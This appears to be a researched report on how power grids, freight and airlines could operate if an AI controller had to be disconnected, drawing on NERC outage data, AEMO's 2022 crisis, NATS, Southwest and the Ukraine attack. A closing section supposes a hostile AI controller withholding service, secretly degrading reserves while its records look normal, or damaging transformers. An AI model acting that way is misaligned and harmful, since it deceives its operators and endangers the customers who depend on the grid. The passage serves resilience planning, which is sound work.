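The later reference document covers 263 failures between 2019 and 2023, again with no such losses. NERC sorts them by what the control room lost:

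| Function lost | Failures, 2019–2023 |
|---|---|
| All monitoring or control | 140 |
| State estimator or contingency analysis | 89 |
| Remote terminal units | 25 |
| Data links with other control rooms | 6 |
| AGC | 3 |

The yearly count fell partly because the reporting rules changed. Since April 2019, companies have had to report only complete losses of monitoring or control that last at least 30 minutes. They can still report partial failures voluntarily, but many appear to have stopped. Complete losses became more common between 2019 and 2022, then dropped to 25 in 2023.

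This is good evidence that dispatchers can work for an hour without their main tools. If each of the 263 failures had carried an independent 1.1 per cent chance of cutting off customers, the chance of at least one doing so would have been about 95 per cent. The true risk from such a failure is therefore probably below 1.1 per cent.

But the failures were short because engineers repaired the software. Many companies now keep a support team on site day and night for the state estimator and contingency analysis, and NERC credits these teams with making failures much shorter. An operator that had removed a hostile AI controller would not be waiting for a repair. Over days or weeks, plants would break down, lines would go out for maintenance and demand would change, so limits from an earlier study would become less reliable.

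The failures also tended to affect one company at a time. Companies that own or operate transmission lines reported 81 per cent of the failures in 2018–2020. The American reliability coordinators, which monitor much wider areas, reported only three in 2019 and two in 2020. A company that had lost its own view of the grid could therefore usually ask someone who still had one. That help might not be available if many control rooms used the same AI and had to disconnect it on the same day.

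Governors and relays also kept working throughout these failures, so the record contains no test of people running a grid without local automation.

Despite this good record, NERC recommends that recovery plans cover the loss of the EMS and other decision tools, and that staff practise carrying out those plans. In 2020, when some staff were working remotely or in split shifts at backup control centres, poor planning for these conditions delayed the response to some failures.

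### Australia's two weeks of manual directions

In June 2022 the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid in the east and south of the country, had to override its market on a larger scale than ever before. Coal and gas were expensive, many power stations were out of service, wind and solar output was low, and winter demand was high. After a week of extreme wholesale prices, the market's rules capped the price at 300 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour in Queensland on 12 June and in the other mainland regions the next day.

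Generators responded by offering much less power, so AEMO began directing them to make their plants available. Without these directions and other emergency measures, supply would at times have fallen short by up to about a third of peak winter demand, according to AEMO's *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022).

AEMO issued 483 notices connected with these directions over two weeks. On 15 June the directions covered almost 5,000 MW of capacity. The busiest day was 17 June, with 110 notices, or one every 13 minutes on average. The last 38 notices, on 23 June, cancelled earlier directions.

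Each direction took more thought than a routine change of output. Control-room staff and planners spoke to plant owners every day about how much fuel or water the plants had left. They also considered how long each plant needed to start, how quickly it could change its output and how long it had to run. A separate team prepared the next day's schedule, so owners had some warning and could arrange fuel.

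People were making the plan, but AEMO's dispatch engine, a conventional optimisation program, still carried it out by setting targets for power plants every five minutes. Staff entered their directions as constraints. At first the engine overrode some of these when they conflicted with a network limit or a shortage of reserves. From about 16 June, staff mostly used another type of constraint, designed for plants that cannot follow instructions, which holds a plant at its last measured output.

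The crisis therefore tested mass manual intervention, but not the loss of the dispatch algorithm. Central dispatch remained "fully operational", according to AEMO's *Market Suspension FAQs* (2022), and staff sent instructions electronically wherever they could. If AEMO had also lost the algorithm, the same staff would have had to calculate and deliver the five-minute targets themselves.

Even with the engine, the manual work overwhelmed part of the system. The added constraints and the shortage of spare capacity often left no solution that satisfied every limit. Staff normally resolve such a conflict by hand once or twice a year, but in June 2022 they faced about 200 in three days, affecting nearly a quarter of the five-minute intervals. At the worst times, up to half the intervals needed manual resolution.

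AEMO suspended the market on the afternoon of 15 June because it could no longer calculate prices as the rules required. Power stations kept running, and AEMO paid them according to a schedule of earlier prices. The unresolved intervals were thus mainly a failure of pricing, which an operator in an emergency can tolerate for a week far more easily than a loss of electricity.

AEMO lifted the suspension on 24 June, having avoided any involuntary load shedding, though it had come close. On the morning of 13 June, the flow of power into Queensland exceeded its secure limit for about an hour. If one large generator had failed during that hour, voltage could have collapsed.

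Staff had already started directing more generation in Queensland that morning. Between 6:00 and 7:30 they called on eight generators or stations with a combined 938 MW, but many did not begin to raise their output until about 6:55. The delay came mostly from the time the plants needed to start and speed up, along with the gaps between directions, so faster telephone calls would have helped only a little.

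A second scare came on the evening of 17 June, when demand on the grid rose by about 900 MW in 15 minutes, partly because solar output was fading. Forecasts had underestimated the rise. AGC normally had at least 220 MW of generation available to correct frequency, but now had only about 60 to 160 MW. Frequency fell to 49.79 Hz. AEMO found that individual plants' automatic responses had probably prevented a much larger fall, so the dispatchers' success depended on local automation here too.

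### How many instructions people can give

Suppose that software sends new targets to 300 plants every five minutes. A control room has five desks, and each call takes two minutes, including the time the plant's staff need to repeat the instruction back. The number of instructions the dispatchers can give is:

Instructions = desks × time available / length of a call

If each call takes two minutes, five dispatchers can make 5 × 5 / 2 = 12.5 calls in five minutes, about 4 per cent of the 300 targets the software sends in that time. The control room would need 120 dispatchers to keep up. Five would take two hours to call every plant once, while the software would send 24 rounds of targets.

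But dispatchers do not need to copy the software. They can leave most plants at a steady output and adjust a few large ones. If they needed the extra 900 MW that Australia's grid needed on the evening of 17 June, the number of calls would depend on how much power each one could bring:

| Extra power from each call | Calls needed for 900 MW | Time with five desks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 9 | 4 minutes |
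| 50 MW | 18 | 8 minutes |
| 5 MW | 180 | 72 minutes |
| 1 MW | 900 | 6 hours |

If the plants are large, dispatchers can make the calls in less than the 15 minutes over which demand rose. But the plants must already be running, with spare capacity and the ability to raise their output quickly, and dispatchers can arrange that only in advance.

An instruction can also cover a longer period. A dispatcher might ask a plant to raise its output by 2 MW every minute from 5 pm to 6 pm. That one call replaces 12 five-minute targets. Dispatchers at five desks can make 150 calls an hour, so they could give 150 plants a new plan every hour.

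Instructions that cover a longer period leave more room for forecasting errors. If dispatchers have planned for demand to grow by 50 MW a minute and it grows by 60 MW, the shortage would reach 600 MW after an hour if uncorrected. By checking every ten minutes, they would find a shortage of about 100 MW and could cover it with one or two calls to large plants. Until then the governors would have to cover the shortage, which takes extra reserve.

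Most of these savings are lost with small batteries. Batteries also run out, which limits how much power dispatchers can have in use at once. Suppose each battery supplies 1 MW for two hours and then stops by itself. Five desks can start 150 batteries an hour, so after two hours the first ones are empty and the total never rises above 300 MW. Buying another thousand batteries would not help, because the limit is how fast dispatchers can make phone calls. They would also need to make more calls to have the batteries recharged.

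One call to a company that manages 1,000 batteries could replace 1,000 separate calls. But the company would need software to pass the instruction on, and the call would achieve nothing if that software were the AI controller the grid operator had just disconnected. Batteries could follow stored schedules without any calls, but they could not then respond to unexpected events.

The two-minute call is an assumption, and complicated work would take longer. Dispatchers must also decide whom to call, check that the extra power will not overload a line, and notice when a plant has not changed its output as agreed. AEMO's busiest day had only 110 notices, although those were formal directions that took much more preparation than a simple change of output.

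### Britain's skipped batteries

Britain's grid operator moved battery dispatch from people to conventional software. The operator, NESO, says dispatch used to be relatively straightforward because the grid had fewer power stations and their output was more predictable. As the number of batteries grew, their owners complained that the control room often skipped batteries and used more expensive gas plants instead.

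NESO's *Skip rates* defines the industry term "skip" as an instruction to one plant when the control room could have taken a cheaper action elsewhere. Some skips are unavoidable, for example when the cheaper plant is behind a congested power line. Others come from the limits of the control room's systems and procedures.

Owners of batteries and other small plants suspected that the control room's engineers were part of the problem. The control room did not explain its choices, and Utility Week reported that owners wondered whether the engineers were simply more comfortable with large conventional power stations. An engineer in a hurry might have a good reason to prefer a large station, since one instruction to it can replace many instructions to batteries, but a battery's owner would see the same result either way.

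In December 2023 the operator introduced a program called bulk dispatch, which lets engineers send hundreds of instructions to smaller plants, according to Industrial News' *National Grid ESO launches Open Balancing Platform*. An older algorithm first calculates how much power each zone should supply. The new program then works out, based on cost, how the plants should meet that target and sends the instructions automatically, as NESO's *Balancing Programme Q&A* explains. The program's developers told Utility Week that they had "taken out that human element".

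Before the launch, NESO estimated that bulk dispatch would let it give 6.5 times as many instructions. NESO relaunched the program for batteries on 8 January 2024. Holness-Mckenzie (2024) reported in *How are individual batteries performing in the Open Balancing Platform?* that the weekly volume of energy NESO dispatched from batteries was 47 per cent higher over the next eight weeks than over the previous eight. About half of the batteries' volume went through the new platform.

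The volume rose much less than the capacity to give instructions, so the number of instructions cannot have been the only limit. Skips also remained common, with the rate for batteries averaging 49 per cent in the first half of 2025 and 38 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026). Both periods came after bulk dispatch was introduced, so the figures do not measure how well people managed without it.

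Pumped storage plants, which store energy by pumping water uphill, are few and large, so dispatchers can easily call each one. Yet their skip rate was higher than that of batteries, at 59 per cent in the first half of 2025 and 49 per cent a year later. Skipping evidently has causes other than the number and size of the units. One was that the control room lacked good information about how much energy batteries had left. Better communication of batteries' availability, introduced in November 2025, was among the changes that reduced skipping.

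Human dispatchers would find the job harder now than they did in 2023. Britain had 7.5 GW of large batteries at the end of 2025, and the government wants 23 to 27 GW by 2030. If the average battery supplied 50 MW, dispatchers at five desks making two-minute calls could reach today's fleet in an hour. With 25 GW of batteries, they would need 3 hours and 20 minutes, which is longer than many batteries can run at full power.

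Bulk dispatch is conventional software, and NESO had published its algorithm by October 2024. If Britain later gave the job to an AI controller, this program would be the obvious fallback, with dispatchers setting the zonal targets if necessary. Skips would then be tolerable, since they cost money but don't cut off anyone's power.

### How long extra staff could keep going

A control room that lost its AI controller could put more people on shift. The number would depend on its existing staff, because dispatchers cannot readily move from one grid to another. A dispatcher who knows which Texas power lines overload on hot afternoons would have to learn a different network before directing power plants in Ohio.

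Imagine a control room with five desks and 30 qualified dispatchers. Five desks need 5 × 168 = 840 hours of work a week, so each dispatcher spends an average of 28 hours at a desk. The rest of their time goes on training, leave and other duties. In an emergency, managers could cancel most of these:

- At 60 hours a week each, 30 dispatchers supply 1,800 hours, enough for ten desks day and night.
- At 48 hours a week, they supply 1,440 hours, enough for eight desks.
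- If five of them fell ill or resigned, the other 25 could staff seven desks at 48 hours a week.

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real control room. Sixty-hour weeks might be bearable for two or three weeks and 48-hour weeks for a few months, although night shifts and the strain of an emergency could shorten both periods. Australia's crisis lasted two weeks, and AEMO needed to issue fewer directions towards the end because some large plants had returned to service.

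Doubling the desks from five to ten would double the number of calls to 25 every five minutes, still far short of 300. Extra staff are therefore most useful if the grid has enough large plants for dispatchers to direct, or if the dispatchers have a program to send out their decisions. Extra staff could also keep the service going while engineers install a conventional solver, but three months of extra staffing would not be enough if the installation took six.

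Recruits would arrive too late for a short emergency. NERC certifies North American operators through four different examinations, but passing one does not teach a person the details of a particular grid. The duties they have to learn include controlling frequency, managing congestion, directing voltage control and coordinating the response when something goes wrong (ERCOT job advertisement carried by Electric Energy Online, 2026).

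In *How do you replace the retiring experts?*, an old Electricity Forum interview, the grid operator for the American Midwest described how it trained replacements. It hired engineering graduates on full salaries and taught them in small classes that ended with the standard certification test. Every other week, each trainee sat beside an employee who was about to retire. The first two groups produced seven people in total.

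NESO has also added few control room staff recently. When it promised battery owners in 2024 that it would strengthen the control room, it brought in six new starters. Six more people are useful for handling batteries with the help of software, but they would make little difference without it.

Grid operators already have more to do than they used to. A NERC director said that operators and generators now have to do things they "were never originally designed to do at this scale and pace", the American Public Power Association reported. A utility that expects AI to absorb this extra work may not hire more dispatchers, and would then have fewer people to call in if it had to switch the AI off.

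Experienced dispatchers also train new ones. ERCOT's job advertisement lists mentoring less experienced operators as a duty. A control room that puts every qualified person on a desk can double its capacity for a few weeks, but it has nobody left to train the recruits who would relieve them.

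## Logistics without AI: routing, scheduling and dispatch

Freight companies have more time than grid operators to replace an AI controller. A lorry that leaves two hours late does not stop the others, and a warehouse can fill orders from stock while staff work out what to reorder. But logistics involves a huge number of small decisions, and some companies now give AI more of them than their remaining staff could make by hand.

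Planners forecast demand, decide where to keep stock, match loads with lorries, choose routes, assign crews and control traffic. In the best-documented cases, AI contributes most to the first three jobs. Conventional software and people still do much of the work in the other three.

### Forecasting demand and placing stock

Retailers have to order products before they know how many customers will buy them. Amazon uses an AI model to forecast demand for hundreds of millions of products a day. Its earlier systems relied on sales history, while the new model also uses data on weather and holidays. Amazon reports a 10 per cent improvement in long-term national forecasts for sales events, and 20 per cent in regional forecasts for millions of popular items.

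Amazon's software acts on these forecasts. Its supply-chain system, SCOT, decides what to buy and where to keep it, a company director told the trade publication Supply Chain Dive. SCOT combines machine learning with conventional optimisation. Its forecasting first used separate models and later moved to deep learning, according to Amazon Science.

A retailer that had to go back to simpler forecasts could make up for their errors by keeping more safety stock, the extra units held in case demand is higher than expected. A standard formula is:

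Safety stock = *z* × *σ* × √*L*

Here *σ* is the typical error in a day's forecast, *L* is the number of days until a new order arrives, and *z* depends on how often the retailer is willing to run out. A *z* of 1.645 gives a 5 per cent chance of running out before the order arrives. If *σ* is 40 units and *L* is nine days, the warehouse needs 1.645 × 40 × 3 = 197 units. If Amazon's 20 per cent improvement means that errors are a fifth smaller, losing the model would raise *σ* from 40 to 50, and the warehouse would need 247 units. The extra 50 units would cost money, but customers would find the product in stock about as often as before.

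Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, has given AI more direct control. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, describe a reinforcement-learning program that has managed orders for everything Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall site since October 2025. That is more than 100,000 products, kept in about 20 warehouses. The program follows an old rule from inventory theory:

Order = target − (stock on hand + stock already on its way), or zero if the result is negative

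The program orders enough stock to bring the total on hand and on the way up to a target. If the target is 500 units, with 300 on hand and 80 on the way, it orders 120. A neural network determines the target by setting the weights for recent sales, forecasts and a constant. Staff could replace the network with fixed weights and leave the rest of the rule unchanged.

Alibaba also used a conventional method for a large part of its product range. The method estimated demand for each product, then used standard optimisation tools to calculate the best order to place. A team of engineers with one or two scientists could maintain it, whereas the company's earlier reinforcement-learning programs needed a dedicated team of scientists.

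Returning to its previous methods of ordering stock would cost Alibaba little. The company used data from April 2025 to simulate what those methods would have ordered. With the new program, imported products spent about one day less in the warehouse and domestic products about two days less, while products ran out about as often. Alibaba estimated that this saved 13.3 million yuan a year in financing costs, on stock worth 5 billion yuan. The previous methods included some earlier AI, so the saving is only a rough guide to the cost of returning to conventional software.

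However, the AI saved money by cutting stock by an estimated 7 per cent, and that stock would have given Alibaba more time to recover from a failure. The company typically reviews orders every four or seven days and waits five or seven days for delivery. If it disconnected the AI just after a weekly order, the first goods ordered by the older method might not arrive for 14 days. The AI's last order would arrive before then, so most shortages would appear in the second week.

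### Booking freight and matching loads

Freight brokers find lorries for companies with goods to move. Their staff traditionally spent much of the day reading emails, quoting prices, booking warehouse times and tracking loads. C.H. Robinson, a large American broker with 75,000 customers, now uses hundreds of connected AI agents for this work. C.H. Robinson (2026) reports that the agents quote a price in 32 seconds, process an order in 90, and book appointments at 42,000 locations. AI also recommends loads to haulage companies, which book them four times faster. In October the broker extended its agents to international freight, cutting quote times from days to minutes, according to The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026).

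Conventional software is well suited to matching lorries with loads. Suppose lorry A is 10 km from load 1 and 20 km from load 2, while lorry B is 15 km from load 1 and 60 km from load 2. A dispatcher who sends A to its nearest load leaves B with a 60 km drive, for a total of 70 km without cargo. Both loads still get delivered, but sending A to load 2 and B to load 1 reduces the total to 35 km. Mathematicians have had efficient methods for finding the best match since the 1950s.

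Conventional software would have more trouble with the emails, from which the agents extract the place, time and size of each load. As with outage requests on a grid, a form with fixed fields could collect the routine details, but staff would have to handle the rest.

C.H. Robinson may no longer have enough people to do this work without AI. Its chief executive, Dave Bozeman, told Brady (2026), in *C.H. Robinson’s CEO is running his AI transformation on Lean principles*, that AI agents now track loads, schedule appointments and respond to requests for quotes, and that the hundreds of people who used to do this have moved to other work. "You don't simply add heads back into those old jobs later," he said. Average headcount was 10.8 per cent lower in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, according to company results carried by Business Wire, although the company had also sold its European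 road-freight business.

C.H. Robinson says its goal is not to replace people, but it also reports that productivity has risen by more than 60 per cent since the end of 2022 (Ohlemeier, 2026, *C.H. Robinson Extends Multi-Year Outperformance in Q2 2026 as Lean AI Transformation*). If productivity fell back to its 2022 level, the present staff could handle about 63 per cent of the present volume (1/1.6). They might handle more, since some of the improvement came from reorganising the work, or less if they had forgotten how to do the old jobs.

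UPS depends on AI more heavily for customs paperwork. In March 2025 it handled 13,000 packages a day entering the United States and cleared 21 per cent of them without manual work. The United States then ended an exemption for low-value packages, so far more of them needed formal clearance. By September UPS was handling 112,000 packages a day and clearing 90 per cent without manual work, Supply Chain Dive reported. The company's chief executive credited AI agents.

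By these figures, staff handled about 10,300 packages a day in March and 11,200 in September. They had never processed anything close to 112,000 in a day. If UPS lost the automation and its staff kept working at the September rate, the backlog would grow each day by about 100,800 packages, or nine days' work. UPS could put medicines first and leave clothes in a warehouse. The government could also simplify the forms or restore the exemption, which would remove much of the work that UPS needs AI to do.

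### Routing vehicles

A van with 10 stops can visit them in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 different orders. A computer that checked a million orders a second would finish in less than four seconds, but with 20 stops it would need about 77,000 years. Sharing 10 stops among three vans gives about 240 million possible plans, and a real plan must also fit the size of the vans, drivers' working hours and the times when customers are in.

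Routing software does not need to check every possibility. A simple rule is to drive to the nearest stop that the van has not yet visited. Imagine a depot on a straight road, with one stop 4 km to the west and two others 3 km and 11 km to the east:

1. The van goes to the stop 3 km east, which is the nearest.
2. The western stop is now 7 km away and the far eastern stop is 8 km away, so the van goes west.
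3. It drives 15 km to the last stop and 11 km back to the depot, for a total of 36 km.

The shortest route is 30 km. A second rule could find it by swapping pairs of stops and keeping any swap that shortens the route. Here, swapping the last two stops is enough. Conventional routing programs make many improvements of this kind and stop when they run out of time, so they usually have a usable route even if a better one exists.

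A worse plan can still cause a backlog if every van already works a full shift. Suppose a depot has 100 vans, and each delivers 100 parcels a shift on routes planned by AI. If routes planned without AI take 10 per cent longer, each van delivers about 91 parcels, and about 900 are left at the depot that evening. Unless the depot adds 10 vans or accepts fewer parcels, the backlog will grow every day.

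Having no plan is much worse. If the list of addresses is only in the system the company has just disconnected, drivers with full vans won't know where to deliver. A daily copy of the orders, stored elsewhere, would let dispatchers divide them by postcode and leave each driver to choose a route.

In the 2010s, UPS planned drivers' routes with ORION, a conventional optimisation program. In a June 2026 statement, the company said it wants to use AI throughout planning, routing and execution. The Next Web's *UPS is building a real-time digital twin of its entire logistics network* describes a digital copy of the network that will update every 10 minutes. ORION or a similar program could be the company's fallback if engineers keep it working and supply it with current data.

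Language models can also prepare a problem for a conventional solver. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (2026), a survey, describes models that turn instructions in ordinary language into routing programs. It recommends separate checks that the resulting routes are feasible. A planner could replace such a model by entering the restrictions directly, but this would be much slower.

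Some of what AI has already produced would still be useful without it. Amazon's AI mapping system, Wellspring, has matched more than 2.8 million American flats to the right buildings and found convenient parking for 4 million addresses. Amazon could keep using that map after turning Wellspring off, though it would gradually go out of date.

A company that had no conventional routing program would struggle to install one quickly. *PortAgent* (2025) reports that moving vehicle-dispatching software to a new port terminal can involve operations staff, an optimisation specialist and a software engineer, whose checks and corrections can take weeks or months. The paper proposes using a language model to speed this up, but that would be little help to a port that had just stopped trusting AI.

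### Britain's flight-plan failure

Air traffic controllers direct aircraft themselves, but they rely on software for information about which flights are coming. On 28 August 2023 that software failed at NATS, the company that controls most of Britain's airspace. The system was conventional, but its failure is evidence of how much planning work people can take over. *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) presents an independent panel's investigation for the Civil Aviation Authority.

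The problem began at 8:32 am with the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included a point in North Dakota with the code DVL, which is also the code for Deauville in France. The program matched the code to the wrong place and calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it. It shut down to avoid sending bad data to controllers. The backup ran the same software on the same plan and shut down too, about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

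Staff immediately began typing in flight data by hand. With seven terminals, they could enter about 60 plans an hour, compared with about 800 for the automatic system at busy times. The system held flight data for the next four hours, which gave engineers some time to find the fault.

At 800 plans an hour, 3,200 would arrive in four hours, and staff could enter only 240 of them. Entering the other 2,960 would take another 49 hours, even if no more came in. NATS staff instead concentrated on updating the data for aircraft already in the air, because controllers needed accurate information to keep those aircraft apart.

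NATS and Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, reduced the number of flights to match. They allowed 360 an hour in British airspace from 11:00, then cut the limit to 60 shortly after noon and to 30 at 13:00. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03.

The manual fallback kept aircraft safe, and nobody reported a safety incident caused directly by the failure. But it disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people and cost airlines, passengers and others an estimated £75 million to £100 million. Restricting flights has the same purpose as load shedding on a grid, but passengers still on the ground can wait more easily than customers without power.

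NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff could provide 80 per cent of the automatic system's capacity during the busiest seven months of the year. They would cost £10.75 million a year, and would have to prevent a failure like this one every seven to nine years to pay for themselves. NATS also expected them to make more errors, which it considered an unacceptable risk. The panel agreed that a full manual backup was not justified, but recommended that NATS look for smaller improvements.

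Most of the delay came from finding someone who understood the fault. An engineer took an hour and a half to reach the site, and NATS did not contact the software's manufacturer for more than four hours. The manufacturer then found a solution in about 30 minutes. If NATS had been replacing a hostile AI controller instead of repairing a trusted system, its staff might have had to keep entering flight plans by hand for weeks.

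### The collapse of Southwest's crew schedules

An airline must give every flight a crew that is in the right city, rested and within its legal working hours. Conventional software treats this as an optimisation problem. It lists possible duties, each of which is a sequence of flights that one crew could work. If *x*<sub>*j*</sub> is 1 when the airline uses duty *j* and 0 when it does not, *c*<sub>*j*</sub> is the cost of that duty, and *a*<sub>*ij*</sub> is 1 when duty *j* includes flight *i*, the program minimises

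Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *c*<sub>*j*</sub> *x*<sub>*j*</sub>

subject to Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *a*<sub>*ij*</sub> *x*<sub>*j*</sub> = 1 for every flight *i*, so that each flight has exactly one crew.

In December 2022 a winter storm hit the United States, and Southwest Airlines cancelled 16,900 flights over 11 days. The cancellations stranded more than two million passengers, according to ch-aviation. The Department of Transportation later fined the airline $140 million over its treatment of passengers. The airline's Senate testimony gives a better account of what happened to the schedules.

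Southwest used an optimisation program called SkySolver to reassign crews. Andrew Watterson, the airline's chief operating officer, testified that late schedule changes came faster than staff could deal with them, BTW Media reports. Crew assignments went out of date, and SkySolver could not find crews for the uncovered flights. Watterson said in Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?* that the program was still running, but the airline had no way to catch up once the records were behind.

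The pilots' union put more of the blame on management. In a document published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the union called Southwest's scheduling practices outdated and pointed out that other airlines had used the same program through the same storm without trouble. The union was in a dispute with the airline, but managers also knew their tools were inadequate. During the crisis the head of crew scheduling told employees that the company had "long been aware" of the limitations, according to The Air Current's *Southwest Airlines and the anatomy of an IT meltdown*.

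A single cancelled flight can start a chain of changes. Suppose that Captain Lee is due to fly from Denver to Chicago and then from Chicago to Nashville:

1. Southwest cancels the Denver flight, so the Nashville flight has no captain.
2. A scheduler gives it to Captain Patel, who is already in Chicago and was going to fly to Dallas.
3. The Dallas flight now has no captain, and neither does the flight that Patel was going to take from Dallas the next morning.

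If the scheduler has not yet recorded the change, the software still shows Patel on the way to Dallas. It treats both of Patel's old flights as covered, so any new plan it makes will be wrong. Other crews are using up their legal working hours while they wait for instructions, so fewer people are available.

A simple model shows how the backlog can feed itself. Suppose that the weather causes *a* new changes an hour, staff complete *c* changes an hour, and each completed change creates *r* more on average. The backlog then grows by *a* − (1 − *r*)*c* changes an hour. If staff can complete 100 an hour:

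| Changes caused by the weather, per hour | Further changes created by each one completed | Effect on the backlog, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 | Falls by 10 |
| 80 | 0.4 | Grows by 20 |
| 80 | 0.7 | Grows by 50 |
| 20 | 0.7 | Falls by 10 |

These numbers are illustrative. As records go out of date, *r* rises because more of the new assignments turn out to be impossible. If *r* reaches 1, working faster doesn't help, since every completed change creates another. The airline then has to stop making piecemeal changes and cancel enough flights to start again from a schedule it can trust. Southwest eventually did this, flying about a third of its timetable for several days while it moved crews and aircraft back into position.

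Anyone replacing an AI scheduler would need the same accurate records. A conventional program can start planning within minutes, but only if it has records of where every crew is and how many hours each has worked. If the AI held the only current records, staff would first have to contact the crews. A haulage company could do this more easily than an airline by letting its drivers finish their current loads and report in when empty.

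### Freight compared with the grid

A freight network doesn't need second-by-second control the way a power grid's frequency does, so dispatchers can make the most important decisions first. For example, they can send insulin today and leave garden furniture until next week.

No one is in charge of the whole freight network. When Australia's electricity market failed in 2022, its operator, AEMO, could direct power stations across several states and had one program to carry out its plan. In freight, thousands of companies decide where lorries go, and they keep their orders, prices and loading times private. If a large broker lost its AI agents, a competitor would have the staff and software to move some of the freight, but it would not know what the broker's customers needed until they called.

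This separation also protects the network, since a failure at one company leaves the others running. The protection is weaker if the companies all rely on the same few AI models. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) tested this in a simulated freight market, where fifty agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each chose haulage companies for 30 days. On the first day, the same company was every model's most frequent choice and received up to 76 per cent of requests. Each company could take only a limited number of loads, so the agents had to offer the rest to their next choices.

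The simulated agents were not hostile, and they agreed because they saw the same information. In the simulation, changing what the booking platform displayed reduced the concentration more than changing the model did. But if a hundred brokers all had to disconnect the same model on the same day, they could not send their customers to each other. Conventional backups would not help either if whatever forced the disconnection also disabled ordinary computers, as the NotPetya malware did in 2017 and a faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024.

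### How long stocks would last

How long people can wait for a substitute depends on how much is in stock and how much the substitute can deliver. If *S* is the stock in days of normal demand and *q* is the fraction of normal deliveries that still arrive, the stock lasts:

Days of supply = *S* / (1 − *q*)

Three days' stock lasts three days if deliveries stop, 10 days if the fallback maintains 70 per cent of them, and 30 days if it maintains 90 per cent. Panic buying can cancel the extra days gained from partial deliveries. If purchases doubled and 70 per cent of deliveries arrived, the stock would last 3 / (2 − 0.7) = 2.3 days.

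Official targets and reserves give a rough idea of *S*:

| Goods | Official target or reserve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Food at home | The European Commission's 2025 preparedness strategy encourages households to keep supplies for at least 72 hours | Many households have less |
| Staple foods | Switzerland requires companies to hold three to four months' supply of staples such as sugar, rice and cooking oil | Many countries have no such reserve, and fresh food does not keep |
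| Fuel | Net importers in the International Energy Agency must hold oil equal to at least 90 days of net imports | Some of it is crude oil, which needs refining |
| Medicines | In 2018 Britain asked drug companies to hold six weeks of extra stock in case Brexit interrupted imports | Some medicines cannot be stored |

A fuel reserve equal to 90 days of net imports can last less than 90 days. A country that uses 1 million barrels a day and imports 600,000 must hold 54 million barrels, which would last 54 days if imports and domestic production both stopped. Medicine stocks vary even more in how long they last. Hospitals make a radioactive tracer for scans from molybdenum-99, which has a half-life of 66 hours. Only about 17 per cent of it remains after a week, so somebody has to keep organising deliveries.

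National reserves also don't help a town until lorries deliver them. With reserves on this scale, companies would have weeks or months to replace the AI that forecasts demand and plans purchases, but perhaps three days to get some food moving to shops. Dispatchers could plan the first deliveries on paper. If a region has 300 shops and each gets a standard load of staples every two days, they must arrange 150 trips a day, which 50 lorries could make at three trips each. Some shops would run out of rice while others had too much, and managers could phone dispatchers to adjust the next loads.

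## When the AI controller is hostile rather than broken

A hostile AI controller could obstruct recovery, possibly while the control-room screens still looked normal. Nobody was trying to prolong the failures at NATS and Southwest, and service recovered once engineers found the fault or managers reset the schedule.

### Withdrawal, degradation and damage

The simplest hostile act is for the controller to stop choosing setpoints, perhaps until people meet some demand. If a conventional solver takes over, customers lose the AI's savings but keep their electricity.

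A controller could also degrade the service without anyone noticing. It might keep less power in reserve than its records show, or delay urgent maintenance on a line. A substitute helps only after someone decides to use it, and it has to start from the state in which the AI left the system. If the AI spent the autumn running down hydroelectric reservoirs, the solver that replaces it in December starts the winter with little water.

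Damage to equipment is the hardest to reverse, since no controller can send power through a burnt-out transformer. Suppose a substation has three 200 MW transformers and a peak demand of 380 MW. It can lose one transformer and still serve everyone. If it loses two, it can serve only about half the peak demand, and the operator has to rotate power cuts until a replacement arrives.

That could take years. Tuddenham's *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (2026) reports that the usual American wait for a transformer has risen from about six months to more than two years in the past four years. Large units can take longer. A 2025 survey reported in Power Magazine found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect generators to the grid. Analysts cited by pv magazine USA (2026) put some waits at four years, and *Material and equipment unavailability*,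 from the regional reliability organisation MRO, gives more than five years for large substation transformers in 2024.

Manufacturers have to design and test each large transformer individually. Transport alone can add months, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*, because a transformer can weigh 100 to 400 tons and some need one of only about 10 suitable railcars in the United States. A suitable spare would avoid most of the wait. American planning rules make utilities assess how they would manage without equipment that takes more than a year to replace, but MRO notes that the rules do not require a firm solution.

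Utilities may therefore prefer a deliberate blackout to the risk of damage. Lee and Conway, in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, suggest that a utility that detects tampering might switch off a line or reduce a generator's output, much as some utilities cut power when wildfires are likely. If the utility switched off the substation in the example for a day, customers would lose one day's supply. Losing two transformers could cut the supply by up to 47 per cent for 128 weeks (896 days), which is equivalent to losing all of it for about 420 days. Without a spare transformer, the one-day shutdown would be worthwhile even if the chance of damage were only 1 in 400.

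### Ukraine's distribution companies in 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which is based on interviews with staff, the three attacks came within 30 minutes of each other. The intruders used the companies' own control systems to open circuit breakers. They also disabled computers, communication links and backup power that staff would have needed to restore power.

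After a cyber attack on Ukraine's power grid, staff switched to manual operation. One company, Kyivoblenergo, was without 30 of its substations for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the cybersecurity training body SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC. Power was back within about six hours. Lee and Conway, who helped investigate the attack, give much of the credit to operators who still knew how to run the grid by hand and had practice in recovering from lightning strikes and broken equipment. The companies then operated without their automation for almost a year.

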